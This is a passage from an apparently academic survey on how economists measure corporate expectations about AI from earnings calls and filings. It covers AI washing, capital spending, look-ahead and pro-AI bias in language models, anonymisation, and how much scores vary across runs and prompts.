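The "current" filter makes the July 2025 draft hard to interpret as a test of expectations. Suppose an insurer's chief executive truthfully tells investors that the company's 30 data scientists are building a fraud detector, and two years later it still has 30. The insurer talked more about AI without adding staff, which Li reads as a sign of AI washing. But a claim about current work should match the staff a firm has now, and there is no reason it should predict further hiring.

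In a 2026 poster for the same paper, Li defines talk as plans to invest in AI in-house. The poster again reports that past talk doesn't predict later AI staff within firms. This result is more damaging for plans than for descriptions of current work, because later hiring is a much fairer test of plans. Li also made the staff measure stricter by having a language model check that each role contributed to in-house AI development.

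The two versions test different things. The talk in the draft is closest to an adoption measure, and the talk in the poster is closer to an expectation score. Neither records what managers expect AI to achieve. A bank may plan to hire 50 AI engineers because its rivals are doing so. Another firm may expect AI to halve its costs but plan to buy everything from a supplier. Li's filter would ideally remove that firm, so its expectations wouldn't appear in the score.

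### Capital spending

Kalyani and Li (Huiyu Li, a different economist) found a strong link between AI talk and investment. They used the dictionary measure described earlier, which subtracts negative from positive words in sentences about AI. They call a firm AI-positive in a quarter if its score is more than one standard deviation above the average for 2012 to 2025. Almost 25 percent of public firms were AI-positive by the third quarter of 2025, compared with almost none in 2016.

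The economists add up spending within each group, so firms with large budgets largely determine the 25-point gap in investment growth between AI-positive and other firms in 2025. AI-positive firms contributed 11 percentage points to the growth of public firms' capital investment that year, and those in the top 1 percent by assets contributed 10 of those points. For R&D, the largest firms contributed 7 of the AI-positive group's 8 points. Many smaller AI-positive firms did not increase their investment much.

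The economists also measure tone and spending in the same quarter, so they can't tell from the 25-point gap whether optimism came before investment. A company will naturally talk about AI while it is building data centres.

The conclusion has also changed over time. In October 2024, *AI Hype or Reality?* (Bass, Dueholm and colleagues, 2024) reported that capital and R&D spending had not risen in step with talk about AI. Kalyani and Li's data are consistent with this for the early period. AI-positive firms' investment grew more slowly than other firms' in 2023 but later overtook it, and by 2025 the gap was large. A researcher who checked the scores in 2023 might therefore have dismissed them as hype.

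In *Research in Commotion*, Soto (2025) tests whether a change in a firm's own talk comes before a change in its investment. Soto's AIR Index (short for AI R&D) measures how similar a firm's answers on earnings calls are, on average, to the abstracts of the 100 most cited computer science papers from each of the previous three years. To compare them, a program turns each answer and abstract into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. The index covers 4,589 firms.

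When a firm's index rose by one standard deviation, the annual growth of its capital spending was about 1 percentage point higher, starting the next quarter and lasting about a year. Soto compared each firm with itself over time and with others in its industry, and controlled for how often managers used the phrases "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". Capital spending had not been growing unusually fast in the six quarters before the rise. The link also held in data that ended in 2015, before ChatGPT.

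Soto found no effect on sales per employee or on the number of employees, even three years later. This differs from Rice and Guerrini's finding that employment grew more slowly after firms adopted AI, although they measured AI use rather than technical talk. Soto suggests that firms need time to reorganise before AI raises productivity. We therefore can't tell from the lack of an effect whether managers' expectations of higher productivity were insincere, mistaken or just early.

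The AIR Index is also an example of a measure that predicts an outcome without measuring a belief. An engineer who describes a neural network in detail will score high even if the company expects to lose money on it. A manager who says "AI will let us run the office with half the people" will probably score low, because few computer science abstracts contain sentences like that. In 2015, the index rose partly because of firms in fields such as biology and chemicals. One of Soto's examples is a drug company that described its "big data approach" to cancer.

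### Why the results differ

| | Boyuan Li | Kalyani and Li | Soto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the measure records | Amount of talk about in-house AI work | Tone and amount of talk about AI | Similarity to computer science research |
| Firms that sell AI | Mostly excluded | Included | Included |
| Comparison | Each firm with itself | Groups of firms, by total spending | Each firm with itself |
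| Outcome | AI share of staff | Capital and R&D spending | Capital spending |
| Result | No link in recent years | About 25 points faster growth in 2025 | About 1 point faster growth for a year |

The treatment of firms that sell AI probably matters most. Boyuan Li left them out to study companies that use AI to improve their own business, while Kalyani and Li's result depends on them. Amazon spent $34.2 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2025 and told analysts that this went mainly to its cloud business, to support demand for AI and other services. When Amazon's managers speak well of AI, they expect customers to rent more of its computers, whereas an insurer's managers who use the same words expect their own staff to get more done.

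The outcomes differ too. A cloud company that expects AI to succeed builds data centres, which count as capital spending. A carmaker that expects to develop its own AI hires engineers, who appear in Li's staff data. But an insurer that expects AI to speed up its claims department may pay a monthly fee for a service, which is neither capital spending nor hiring. In both datasets, it would look like a firm that hadn't acted on its expectations. Kalyani and Li note that many smaller firms rely on the largest ones for AI infrastructure, so this case is probably common.

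Testing both measures against both outcomes would help to separate these explanations. If Li's talk measure predicted capital spending once AI sellers were included, but still failed to predict anything for insurers and retailers, the sellers would account for much of the disagreement. Researchers would also need data on what firms that buy AI pay their AI suppliers, which the firms' accounts usually don't list separately.

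### Looking for evidence in the words

A stricter prompt can remove some empty talk before researchers compare the scores with outcomes. In *Organizational Technology Ladders*, Gregor Schubert has a model process passages about generative AI in three steps. The model first rejects passages that aren't about the company's own use, such as an announcement of an AI product for customers. It then decides whether the text supports, contradicts or doesn't address three claims: that the company is investing in generative AI for its own employees, that this has improved results, and that it has harmed them. Under the prompt's rules, excitement about AI doesn't count as investment, but giving a coding assistant to 5,000 developers does. In the last step, the model must act as a "hostile auditor", check that every quotation appears in the passage and downgrade labels that go beyond the evidence.

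Across industries, the share of firms that this method labelled as adopters in 2024 explained 45 percent of the variation in the share that mentioned generative AI in job advertisements, a correlation of about 0.67. Schubert calls the match reassuring, and it suggests that the labels rank industries sensibly. But both measures cover roughly the same period, so the comparison doesn't test whether what firms say predicts their later hiring. Schubert also hand-labelled 25 passages per technology and year, but then used the errors to improve the prompts, so there is no independent measure of the labels' accuracy.

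This method deliberately removes most expectations, because the auditor's instructions treat mistaking a future plan for current use as an error. A researcher who wants to measure expectations could keep the audit but change the rule to count passages that name an effect on the company's own business. The audit would then reject "we are excited about AI" and accept "we expect AI to cut handling costs by a fifth".

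Vague talk about AI can grow even while firms report using it more. In the S&P 500 filings that Karasan studied, the number of AI passages per 100 filings rose from 29 in 2017–2022 to 185 in 2023–2025. Passages that described AI in use rose from about 8 to 25 per 100 filings, though their share of all AI passages halved. Karasan calls this dilution and distinguishes it from AI washing, because a firm can add pages about AI's risks to a filing without exaggerating anything.

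The yearly figures also suggest that firms talked about AI before they used it. In 2023, passages about AI rose from 44 to 71 per 100 filings, while passages about AI in use stayed near 9. Passages about AI in use then rose to 25 in 2024 and 39 in 2025. Karasan didn't test this delay formally, and filings can't prove that firms used the systems they described.

### Who gains from exaggerating

A gap between talk and action is weak evidence of AI washing by itself, because washing means exaggerating, and plans can also fail for honest reasons. Under some definitions, firms also count as washing almost automatically. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026), a study of Chinese companies, labels a firm as washing if its AI rhetoric is in the top 30 percent for its industry and quarter and its average investment over the next four quarters is no higher than the industry median. If rhetoric and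 investment were unrelated, this rule would still flag 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 percent of the observations.

Li's poster counts a washing incident when a firm talks about AI and then hires no AI staff for two years, regardless of how other firms behave. Li found 246 incidents, more of them among smaller manufacturers. The count ends with calls from mid-2022 because later calls didn't yet have two years of data after them, so it leaves out everything firms have said since ChatGPT's release.

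Share prices give managers a motive to talk about AI. In Li's July 2025 draft, one standard deviation more AI talk came with a 0.25 percent higher return in the three days around an earnings announcement, while AI staff made no significant difference. Soto found a similar one-day gain of 0.24 percent for the AIR Index, but none for a simple count of AI phrases. Investors may therefore be better at ignoring buzzwords than Li's result suggests.

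According to Li's poster, the gains from talk reverse to a loss of 1.9 percent within a year if no hiring follows, while one standard deviation more AI staff brings a gain of 9.3 percent. The draft's estimate of the gain from staff was about 25 percent over 360 days, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. The draft also counts talk as empty if the firm had no AI staff in the four quarters after the call. A firm whose business deteriorates may cancel its AI projects and see its shares fall, even if its managers were sincere. Investors would then be reacting to the bad year rather than punishing exaggeration.

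Li therefore looked at managers who had more to gain. After ChatGPT's release, AI talk rose by 0.88 standard deviations more at firms whose chief executives' wealth depended most on the share price than at firms where it depended least. The difference in AI staff was close to zero. However, Li measures this dependence in dollars, so it tends to be largest at big companies, which may have had other reasons to start talking about generative AI. Li controls for size but doesn't allow the effect of size to change after ChatGPT's release.

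Share sales provide a better test, because a firm's incentive to raise its share price changes from one call to the next. Li's poster reports that AI talk increased sharply on calls held within a week of an upcoming share offering, with no increase in AI staff, and that investors rewarded it about seven times as much as usual. Some of these firms may have been raising money for AI projects, which would be a good reason to discuss them. But the pattern is what one would expect if managers slanted their remarks when they had the most to gain. An economist who uses expectation scores could check whether the results change without these calls.

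### Writing for machines

Managers also have to consider the software that reads their words. In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that automated downloads of US companies' annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016. Companies whose reports were downloaded more by software wrote reports that were easier for software to process and avoided words that algorithms treat as negative.

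The evidence that machines caused this change comes from the publication of Loughran and McDonald's word list in 2011. Before then, firms couldn't know which words the list would count as negative. Afterward, measured negativity fell more at firms with many machine readers. Cao and colleagues also found a stronger effect at firms that needed outside financing or faced little risk of lawsuits, which fits the idea that managers weigh the benefits of a better tone against its risks. Managers also seem to have changed how they speak, since audio software rated voices at firms with many machine readers as more positive and excited.

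This affects Kalyani and Li's measure directly, because they use the same word list to decide whether talk about AI is positive. Some of the rise in AI-positive firms since 2016 could come from managers choosing safer words. That word choice is unlikely to explain most of the increase, though, because talking much more about AI raises the score even if the tone stays the same.

Replacing "losses" with "headwinds" may improve a score based on word counts but probably won't improve a language model's score, because the model can recognise both as bad news. Companies can adapt to language models in other ways, though. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* describes a class in which students make a model's reading of an annual report more favourable by reordering its sections, without changing a word. This works partly because some models give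 less weight to the middle of a long document. Other students then try to undo the bias. Researchers can check for this effect by shuffling the parts of a transcript and seeing whether the score changes.

Companies now also use language models to write. *More Than Human*, a study of earnings calls from 2015 to 2024, found that AI-generated language was increasingly common and more positive than other language. This could raise expectation scores even if managers' beliefs stayed the same. But the study found little sign of deception. Managers with stronger incentives to mislead investors used less AI-generated text, and analysts' forecast errors were smaller where companies used more of it.

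The evidence from written reports is less reassuring. Esade's *When AI writes risk* describes an analysis of more than 5 million sentences about risk from US companies' reports. AI-generated sentences became 38 percent more common after ChatGPT's release, and investors seemed to learn less from sections with more of them. These findings depend on software that guesses whether a person wrote a sentence. Few companies can have used AI to draft their risk disclosures in 2019, so a rise of only 38 percent suggests that the software also flagged many sentences that people wrote.

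Li's talk measure uses only the prepared remarks, which companies can rewrite most easily. If optimism about AI rises quickly in those remarks but hardly at all in managers' answers to analysts, the cause is more likely a change in drafting than a change in what managers believe.

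## What the model already knows and favours

A score has look-ahead bias when the model scoring an old text uses what it learned in training about later events. Suppose a chipmaker's chief executive told analysts in 2017, "We see artificial intelligence as a meaningful opportunity for our data-centre business." An analyst listening at the time might have expected modest growth. The training data of a language model trained in 2025 would also include thousands of later articles about soaring demand for AI chips. The score is biased if those articles move the model's answer from "increase" to "increase substantially".

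This bias can make a poor score look good. If the model gives high scores to companies that its training data describes as building data centres, the scores will predict which companies built them, regardless of what managers said in 2017. A historical series of the scores would also overstate how clearly managers foresaw the AI boom.

Models do store this kind of information. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) cites tests in which GPT-4o recalled past closing values of the S&P 500 to within 1 percent, but made very large errors for dates after its training data ended.

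### Reading a text and forecasting from it

Jha and colleagues tell the model to answer only from the transcript, and describe its role as "more passive" than in studies where a model infers the state of the economy from news. Measuring expectations seems safer than forecasting. Remembering the outcome would greatly help a model forecast it, but a manager's stated expectation is already in the transcript, and the correct score is the same whether or not the expectation came true.

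This argument is much weaker for vague statements, which make up much of what firms say about AI. "A meaningful opportunity" doesn't indicate how large the opportunity is, so a model that has to choose between "increase" and "increase substantially" must base its choice on something other than the statement.

Telling a model to ignore later events helps, but it doesn't remove what the model has learned about them. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) gave Llama 2 the opening remarks of 1,000 earnings calls from autumn 2019 and asked what risks each company would face in 2020. The model mentioned "COVID-19", a term that did not yet exist, in 12.2 percent of its answers. When told to consider only information available by the time of the call, the model still mentioned it in 6.8 percent.

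Newer models have the same weakness, mainly on questions that involve later events only indirectly. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested three models, including GPT-4o, by telling them to answer as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. They switched to the older answer on about 82.5 percent of direct questions, such as who was president, but on only 19.2 percent of indirect ones. For example, someone in 2018 would have expected the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, but a model trained on text about the pandemic may still answer 2021. The chipmaker's call is an indirect case because the prompt is about the manager's outlook and doesn't mention what happened to chip demand.

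In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models forecasting questions, some resolved before the models' training ended and some after. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 removed 48 percent of their advantage on the older questions. The instruction worked much better for business questions, where it removed 91 percent, than for politics, where it removed 33 percent. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events are harder to suppress. This is fairly reassuring for scoring a regional insurer's staffing plans but not for scoring Nvidia's expectations, because press coverage of the AI boom has been closer to election coverage than to ordinary company news.

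The two studies had different results for models trained to reason step by step before answering. These models did better than others on the indirect questions in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, but Li and colleagues found that they kept a larger advantage from hindsight. The tasks differ, and working out that the Olympics were once planned for 2020 may be easier than keeping a known result from affecting a probability. The reasoning models' written steps almost never mentioned later events, so a researcher can't rule out look-ahead bias by reading a model's explanation.

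Better prompts may reduce the problem. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) found that two recall-based prompts beat direct questions and step-by-step reasoning, with the largest gains on indirect questions. But all of these experiments ask the model for facts or forecasts, so while they show that the instruction is unreliable, they don't measure how much hindsight affects the score a model assigns to a statement it is given.

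### Looking for hindsight in scores from earnings calls

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, come closer to answering that. They used Llama 3.3 to predict firms' capital spending two quarters ahead from earnings calls, following the method of *ChatGPT and Corporate Policies*. They also asked the model, without giving it a transcript, whether a named company's spending went up or down in a given quarter. It could answer "up", "down" or "unknown", and the researchers defined

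recall = probability of "up" + probability of "down".

For Amazon in the third quarter of 2020, the model gave "up" a probability of about 97 percent, and spending did rise sharply. Average recall fell to almost zero for dates after December 2023, when the model's training data ended. The researchers then estimated an equation of this form:

later spending = a + b × score + c × recall + d × (score × recall).

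The estimate of d was positive, which means the score predicts spending better where the model seems to recall the outcome. One standard deviation more recall strengthened the link between the score and spending by about 12 percent, compared with 32 percent in a similar test with news headlines and share prices. Recall therefore seems to have helped the earnings-call scores predict spending, but only a little.

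The evidence for this modest effect is thin, because the estimate is barely statistically significant. Models also recall most about large, heavily reported companies, whose managers may just describe their spending plans more clearly. The effect disappeared for calls made after the training data ended, which suggests hindsight, but recall was close to zero for all of those calls, so the test had little chance of detecting an effect.

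An economist studying AI could run a simpler version by giving the model the scoring prompt with a company's name and a date but no transcript. The right answer is then always "not stated". If the model answers "large increase" for Nvidia in 2017, that answer must come from its training.

Another approach is to score only calls held after the training data ended. GPT-3.5's data ended in September 2021, so Jha and colleagues used it to score calls from 2022 to 2024. Twelve quarters were too few to test the national score against GDP, so they tested a score for each firm's own prospects instead. It predicted sales for up to four quarters, even when they compared each firm only with itself over time. This is good evidence that such scores can work without hindsight, but it doesn't show how much hindsight there is in the scores for 2006 to 2021, which make up most of their series.

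Wu and colleagues compared calls from before and after a model's training cutoff. They used GPT-4o-mini, whose training data ended in October 2023, to score sentiment about a firm's future value, and checked the scores against the share-price reaction to each call. The link was weaker before the cutoff, when hindsight should have made it stronger. Sarkar and Vafa warn that some periods are easier to predict than others, which could hide a bias in a comparison like this. The earlier calls also came from the last year before the cutoff, which left journalists little time to write about what happened next, so they are a much easier test than a call from 2017.

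A researcher can score recent calls about AI with an older model. Llama 3.3, for example, can score calls from 2024 onwards without having read how the boom continued. For calls from 2017, the researcher has to hide the company and date or find a model trained only on older text.

### What removing names and dates costs

Jha and colleagues tried hiding the company and date in a random 15 percent of their transcripts. A small model, Gemma, paraphrased each paragraph and replaced names, industries, products, numbers and dates with placeholders. Other software then removed any of these details that Gemma had missed. Next, the researchers asked GPT-5-nano to guess the company, and they dropped the 34.7 percent of transcripts for which it succeeded. They had the same model score the rest, and the new national score predicted GDP growth in the next quarter about as well as the original.

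The result is encouraging, but the researchers dropped only transcripts whose company the model had guessed, and a model needs to recognise the year, not the company, to predict national GDP from memory. A transcript about bank failures and frozen credit still points to 2008 without its dates. When Sarkar and Vafa removed years and months from calls held over two decades, GPT-4's guesses of the year had a correlation of 0.79 with the true year. GPT-4 also identified 70 percent of companies after they removed the company name, and 61 percent after they removed product names as well. Dropping recognisable companies also removes many of the famous ones, where hindsight is likely to be strongest.

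Removing this information also makes the scores worse. Wu and colleagues give the example of a firm that reports annual income of $10 million, which would be terrible for Apple but excellent for a company that had never made a profit. Without the name and the number, a model can't distinguish the two cases. They measured how much worse the scores became on 7,382 calls held after the models' training data ended, so that hindsight could not affect the comparison.

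Sentiment scores from the original calls, together with standard controls, explained 13.2 percent of the variation in share-price reactions. The figure fell only slightly, to 12.4 percent, when the scores came from calls anonymised with one common program. But when the researchers put both scores in one equation, the original kept most of its explanatory power and the anonymised one lost about two-thirds. Anonymisation hurt GPT-4o's scores more than those of the smaller GPT-4o-mini. It did the most damage when the program removed numbers or the names of companies and people, and when managers spoke vaguely.

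Wu and colleagues tested three methods of anonymising calls. GPT-4o-mini still identified 19 percent of the companies after the most thorough method and 82 percent after the weakest. They conclude that anonymisation can do more harm than the bias it is meant to prevent. That conclusion fits their sample of recent calls, where they found little sign of hindsight, but it is less reliable for a study of what chipmakers expected from AI in 2017.

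Removing the names of products and technologies did no harm in their tests, which concerned a firm's general prospects. When the subject is AI, those names are often the only sign of what the manager is talking about. Take an invented sentence:

> We expect Copilot to cut our coding time by 20 percent by 2027.

After anonymisation, it might read:

> We expect PRODUCT_1 to cut our coding time by NUMBER_1 percent by DATE_1.

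The product could now be a faster laptop, so the model should answer "not stated" to a question about AI. The size and date of the effect are also gone, and these details best distinguish one optimistic manager from another.

Product names and technical terms can reveal a call's date. A call that mentions ChatGPT can't be from before November 2022, and one full of "big data" and "deep learning" is probably several years older. A researcher therefore can't fully hide the period without also hiding the subject. A reasonable compromise is to replace "Copilot" with "an AI coding tool", keep percentages, and change "by 2027" to "within two years". The keyword search for AI passages should come before these replacements, which may remove the product names it looks for.

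### Models trained only on older text

A model trained only on text written before a call can't have learned what happened after it. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve such models, one for each training cutoff year from 2013 to 2024. In a test that used news headlines to pick shares, the researchers compared the models available at the time with the latest one, whose training data covered later events. The latest model's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, was 3.65, against 3.20 for the models available at the time. A second family of dated models showed a similar gain from hindsight, but a third, which performed poorly overall, did not.

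On earnings calls, the effect of training on later text depends on the task. Brini (2026), in *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls*, trained models for each year from 2010 to 2024 on calls up to the end of that year. The models are encoders, which turn text into lists of numbers and don't answer questions. In one family, each year's model continued the training of the previous year's. The later models were better at matching analysts' questions in old calls with managers' answers. Extra training on calls already used to train a model did not produce this gain, so the improvement came from the later text. But the 2024 models were no better than the older ones at forecasting share returns.

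Old text also uses words differently. *NoLBERT* (2025), which describes a model trained only on text from 1976 to 1995, gives the example of "running a program". The phrase once meant organising an event and later meant executing computer code. The vocabulary of AI has changed in a similar way. An insurer's "agents" in 2012 were people who sold policies, but a recent model may interpret "our agents are more productive" as a remark about software.

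The drawback of dated models is their lower quality. *DatedGPT* and similar models are far smaller than the leading commercial models, partly because much less text survives from earlier years. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), which introduces dated models that can follow a prompt, reports that they perform worse than current ones. It suggests using them to gauge the bias by comparing them with ordinary models of similar size. But models from different developers differ in more than their dates, so comparing two versions from one family would be cleaner.

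A researcher could test for hindsight about AI by having the 2017 and 2024 versions score the same sentences from 2017. If hindsight affects the scores, the 2024 version should score chipmakers higher than the 2017 version does, and restaurant chains about the same. Single sentences would suit these small models better than whole transcripts.

### A leaning towards AI

Even a model with no knowledge of later events might rate AI too favourably, because much writing about AI is enthusiastic. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) used three experiments to look for this bias in 11 models.

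In one experiment, researchers asked language models for five recommendations on what to study, which career to choose, what to invest in or what kind of company to start. AI appeared in 75 percent of the lists and usually ranked first when it did. Nobody knows how often AI ought to appear, so the result shows that AI is prominent in the models' advice, but not that the advice is wrong.

The salary experiment had a benchmark. The researchers took 2,004 American job records, half of them for AI jobs, and matched them by occupation, state, industry and pay level. The models overestimated pay by 11.0 percent for AI jobs and 3.5 percent for the others. The researchers then changed only the job title and kept every other detail the same. An AI-related title raised the predicted salary by about 10 percent, while the real difference between the matched jobs was about 2.7 percent. That leaves an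 excess of

1.102 / 1.027 − 1 = 7.3 percent.

The records may understate the "real" difference, however. They give the prevailing wage, a standard rate for similar work in an area, and employers may pay more than this for AI skills. If so, the models exaggerated less than the 7.3 percent suggests. The 10 percent doesn't depend on the benchmark, since it compares the models' own answers.

In the last experiment, the models estimated how many degrees and other qualifications university programmes had awarded. Their overestimates were about 28 percent larger for AI programmes than for similar programmes in fields such as computer science and cybersecurity. This makes it less likely that the models simply favour anything high-tech. All 11 models favoured AI in both the salary and the degree experiments.

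These experiments tested recommendations and estimates, not scores of transcripts. A model guessing a salary has to use its general knowledge, and a job title is a legitimate clue, whereas a model scoring an earnings call has the manager's words to go on. The experiments are a good reason to test expectation scores for the same leaning, but they don't measure how large it is in those scores.

The model's leaning probably raises scores more for vague statements, where the model has to fill in more. A firm that says only that AI is "transformative" could then outscore a rival that gives a modest but exact figure. If the leaning instead added the same amount to every score about AI, the average would be too high but comparisons between firms would be unaffected.

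### Replacing the word "AI"

The title swap suggests a direct test for earnings calls. A researcher takes a few hundred sentences about AI, replaces "AI" with another technology, and has the model score both versions. The prompt should refer to "the technology" in both cases, because if it referred to AI, the model would label the swapped version "not stated".

Precise statements should get the same score either way. If "AI will cut the cost of handling a claim by a fifth" scores higher than "cloud software will cut the cost of handling a claim by a fifth", the model is rating the technology and not the statement. Vague statements are harder to judge, because a reasonable listener may also expect more from "we are rolling out AI" than from "we are rolling out cloud software". Human coders can provide the benchmark, with each coder seeing only one version of a sentence:

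excess = (model's AI score − model's cloud score) − (coders' AI score − coders' cloud score).

Suppose the model averages 0.55 for AI and 0.45 for cloud software, while the coders average 0.49 and 0.45. The model's gap is 0.10 and the coders' gap is 0.04, so the excess is 0.06. The coders may have their own enthusiasm for AI, so the excess shows only whether the model favours AI more than they do.

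The choice of replacement can also affect the scores, because "blockchain" has a reputation of its own and "automation" suggests job losses. It is better to use several technologies, and perhaps an invented product name with no reputation. Some sentences, such as one about training a model on customer data, won't make sense after the swap, and the researcher should drop them before looking at any scores.

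A gap could come from a general bias in favour of AI or from training data that covers AI's later success. Repeating the test with a model whose training ended before the calls would help separate the two, because hindsight couldn't explain any gap that remained.

### Turning the optimism down

Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, found that telling an overly optimistic model to be less optimistic works badly. They had Google's Gemma 2 classify about 2.1 million Reuters news alerts as good or bad for a company's shares. It called 67.6 percent good, but only 0 to 0.2 percent when they added an instruction to be less optimistic.

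They also adjusted the model's internal activity using a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that splits this activity into many features, each associated with a concept. Turning down a feature associated with positive sentiment gradually lowered the share of good news, to 58.4 percent at the lowest setting, and turning it up raised the share to 77.4 percent. Trading on the more cautious classifications gave a Sharpe ratio of 4.51, compared with 4.24 for the unaltered model. With the instructions instead, the ratio fell well below 4.24.

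Instructions may work badly because they change more than the researcher intends. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues told the model to be more risk-averse and asked it to choose between two equally risky projects. Risk should not have affected the choice, but as the instruction became stronger, the model eventually picked the less valuable project. Its internal activity related to capital budgeting had fallen. An instruction to be sceptical about AI could similarly change how a model interprets costs or staffing.

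Steering a model from the inside isn't a ready solution for expectation scores. It requires access to the model's internal workings, which companies such as OpenAI don't give to outside researchers. The experiment also used short news alerts, and share prices showed which setting worked best. Market prices don't measure what a manager believed about AI, so a researcher would have to choose the setting with a hand-coded sample. Turning down positive sentiment would also probably lower the scores for cloud software as well as AI. Rerunning the word-replacement test on the steered model would show whether the gap between the two had closed.

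## Re-scoring the same text with other prompts, models and runs

Re-scoring is the easiest check because it needs no coders, survey or later data. A researcher scores the same texts again, changing only the run, the prompt or the model, and sees how much the scores change. This tests only reliability, but a score that changes a lot must depend on something other than the text.

### Running the same prompt again

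A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. A setting called temperature controls how random its choice of words is. Researchers usually set it to zero, so that the model always takes the most probable word, but small variations remain. *Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026) traces them to the way computers round numbers, which can differ between machines. When two answers are almost equally probable, rounding can decide which one the model gives.

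To measure these variations, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, ran five kinds of task 50 times each with OpenAI models at temperature zero. These are some of the results for GPT-4o-mini:

| Question | Two runs agree | All 50 runs agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will the company's earnings rise or fall? | 99.3% | 97.3% |
| Is this sentence from an annual report about the future? | 99.0% | 96.2% |
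| Is this answer on an earnings call positive, negative or neutral? | 98.6% | 93.8% |
| Does this Federal Reserve sentence lean towards higher or lower interest rates? (five answers) | 88.9% | 55.7% |

The five-answer question most resembles an expectation score, because neighbouring answers such as "increase" and "increase substantially" are hard to tell apart. Two runs gave different answers for about one sentence in nine. A newer model was not always more consistent, since answers from the older GPT-3.5 matched across runs for 93.0 percent of the same sentences.

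Outputs without fixed answers varied more. GPT-4o-mini's summaries of company reports kept almost the same meaning from run to run, but their lengths differed by 8.5 percent on average. Its forecasts of a company's earnings in dollars differed by 6.2 percent, compared with 2.1 percent for the larger GPT-4o.

Combining a few runs removes much of this variation. Wang and Wang took the Federal Reserve sentences on which runs had disagreed and combined several runs by vote. Single runs of GPT-4o-mini matched its most common answer for the sentence 82 percent of the time, compared with about 91 percent for votes of five runs. Averaging five summary lengths cut the typical difference from 8.5 to about 3 percent. Further runs add less, because averaging independent errors shrinks them only with the square root of the number of runs, so going from five runs to 20 halves the error.

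Voting makes answers steadier, but it makes them more accurate only if the model is usually right. Wang and Wang tested this on news sentences where runs had disagreed but most human experts had not. Voting raised GPT-4o-mini's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.75 to 0.84, but lowered GPT-3.5's from 0.29 to below 0.23. This is probably because GPT-3.5 usually chose the wrong answer for these sentences, so voting discarded its occasional correct answers.

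A model can also give a steady answer when the statement is unclear. On news sentences where only half of the human experts chose the same label, each model's repeated labels still matched at least 96.8 percent of the time. If a manager calls AI "a meaningful opportunity", a model may return "increase" in all 50 runs even though careful readers would disagree about the label.

Wang and Wang also simulated 10 million regressions in which the length of a summary affected some outcome. A different run led to the same conclusion about statistical significance in 97 percent of cases. They conclude that researchers have little room for "G-hacking", their term for running a model many times and reporting only the favourable results. This is reassuring about repeated runs, but the simulation treated one run as the truth, so it can't reveal errors that all runs share. A researcher who can also choose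 among prompts and models has much more room to select favourable results.

### Rewording a prompt and changing the question

Studies seem to disagree about how much a prompt's wording affects the scores. In the test of 100 rewordings mentioned earlier, Asirvatham and colleagues had GPT rate 300 snippets of presidential speeches on ten attributes. The prompts ranged from a 32-word command to 563 words of mock-Shakespearean English. The new ratings correlated with those from the standard prompt at 0.76 to 0.98 on average, depending on the attribute. For optimism about technological progress, the attribute most like optimism about AI, the average was 0.94.

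Yet Rice and Guerrini's classifier became much more accurate when the prompt explained what not to count. Çelebi and Penczynski found even larger effects with prompts based on the instructions that economists had written for human coders in three experiments. In one task, the coders had read players' messages from a voting game and judged how many steps ahead each player was thinking. GPT-5.4 matched the coders on 47 percent of the messages when given a one-line description of the task, and on 81 percent when given the full instructions.

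These results are consistent if one separates the wording of a prompt from what the model is asked to decide. Çelebi and Penczynski varied both. Once GPT-5.4 had the full instructions, putting them in bullet points rather than plain paragraphs made little difference, as did telling the model to act as an expert. The rewordings in Asirvatham and colleagues' test also didn't change what the model was asked to decide. Accuracy improved when the prompt added new information about what belonged in each category.

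How much information the model needs depends on the task. When GPT-5.4 had to spot promises in players' messages, the full rules raised its accuracy only from 73 to 74 percent, probably because it had already learned roughly what a promise is. Adding 21 worked examples raised it to 88 percent. In the voting game, having the model reason at length before answering lowered accuracy by 11.5 points when the prompt was only one line long.

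Small models are more sensitive to wording. Reformatting a short prompt significantly changed the accuracy of Qwen 3.5 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, in half of the comparisons, sometimes for better and sometimes for worse. Çelebi and Penczynski kept only messages on which two human coders had agreed, which left out ambiguous remarks. Prompts may matter more for such remarks, which are common when managers talk about AI.

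Asirvatham and colleagues show that changing a term's definition can change a score greatly without either score being wrong. They generated 3,000 social media posts in favour of the environment, a third of them about wildlife. GPT gave the wildlife posts an average of 85 out of 100 when asked how "pro environment" they were. When the researchers defined the term as support for clean energy only, the average fell to 6.

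*The signal is the ceiling* draws the same distinction between wording and decisions, but its experiment found only a small effect from changing how the model decides. GPT-4.1 read about 10,000 comments by baseball fans and predicted how each fan had rated the day from 0 to 10. A new prompt told the model to look first for an overall verdict, then weigh good points against bad, and not to make too much of minor complaints. The share of predictions within one point of the real rating rose from 67 to 69 percent. With the same prompt, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini reached only about 61 percent.

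The comments themselves mattered far more. The better models came within one point for 83 to 86 percent of the clearly positive comments, but for only 42 to 44 percent of those that described problems. A fan who writes about a long queue for parking may still give the day a 9. Decision rules can correct a model's usual mistakes, but they can't supply what the writer left out, such as the effect a manager has in mind when praising AI without naming one.

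A study of AI expectations should therefore report two separate tests. For the first, the researcher rewords the prompt several times without changing any rule. If the scores change, the prompt probably lacks a rule, and reading the passages whose scores changed should show which one. The researcher should compare the rewordings' average scores as well as their correlations, because a rewording that adds ten points to every rating still produces scores that correlate perfectly with the originals.

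The second test changes one rule at a time, such as whether to count silence as zero. The researcher should report the results under each rule separately rather than averaging them, because scores under different rules measure different things.

### Seven models and 1,946 earnings calls

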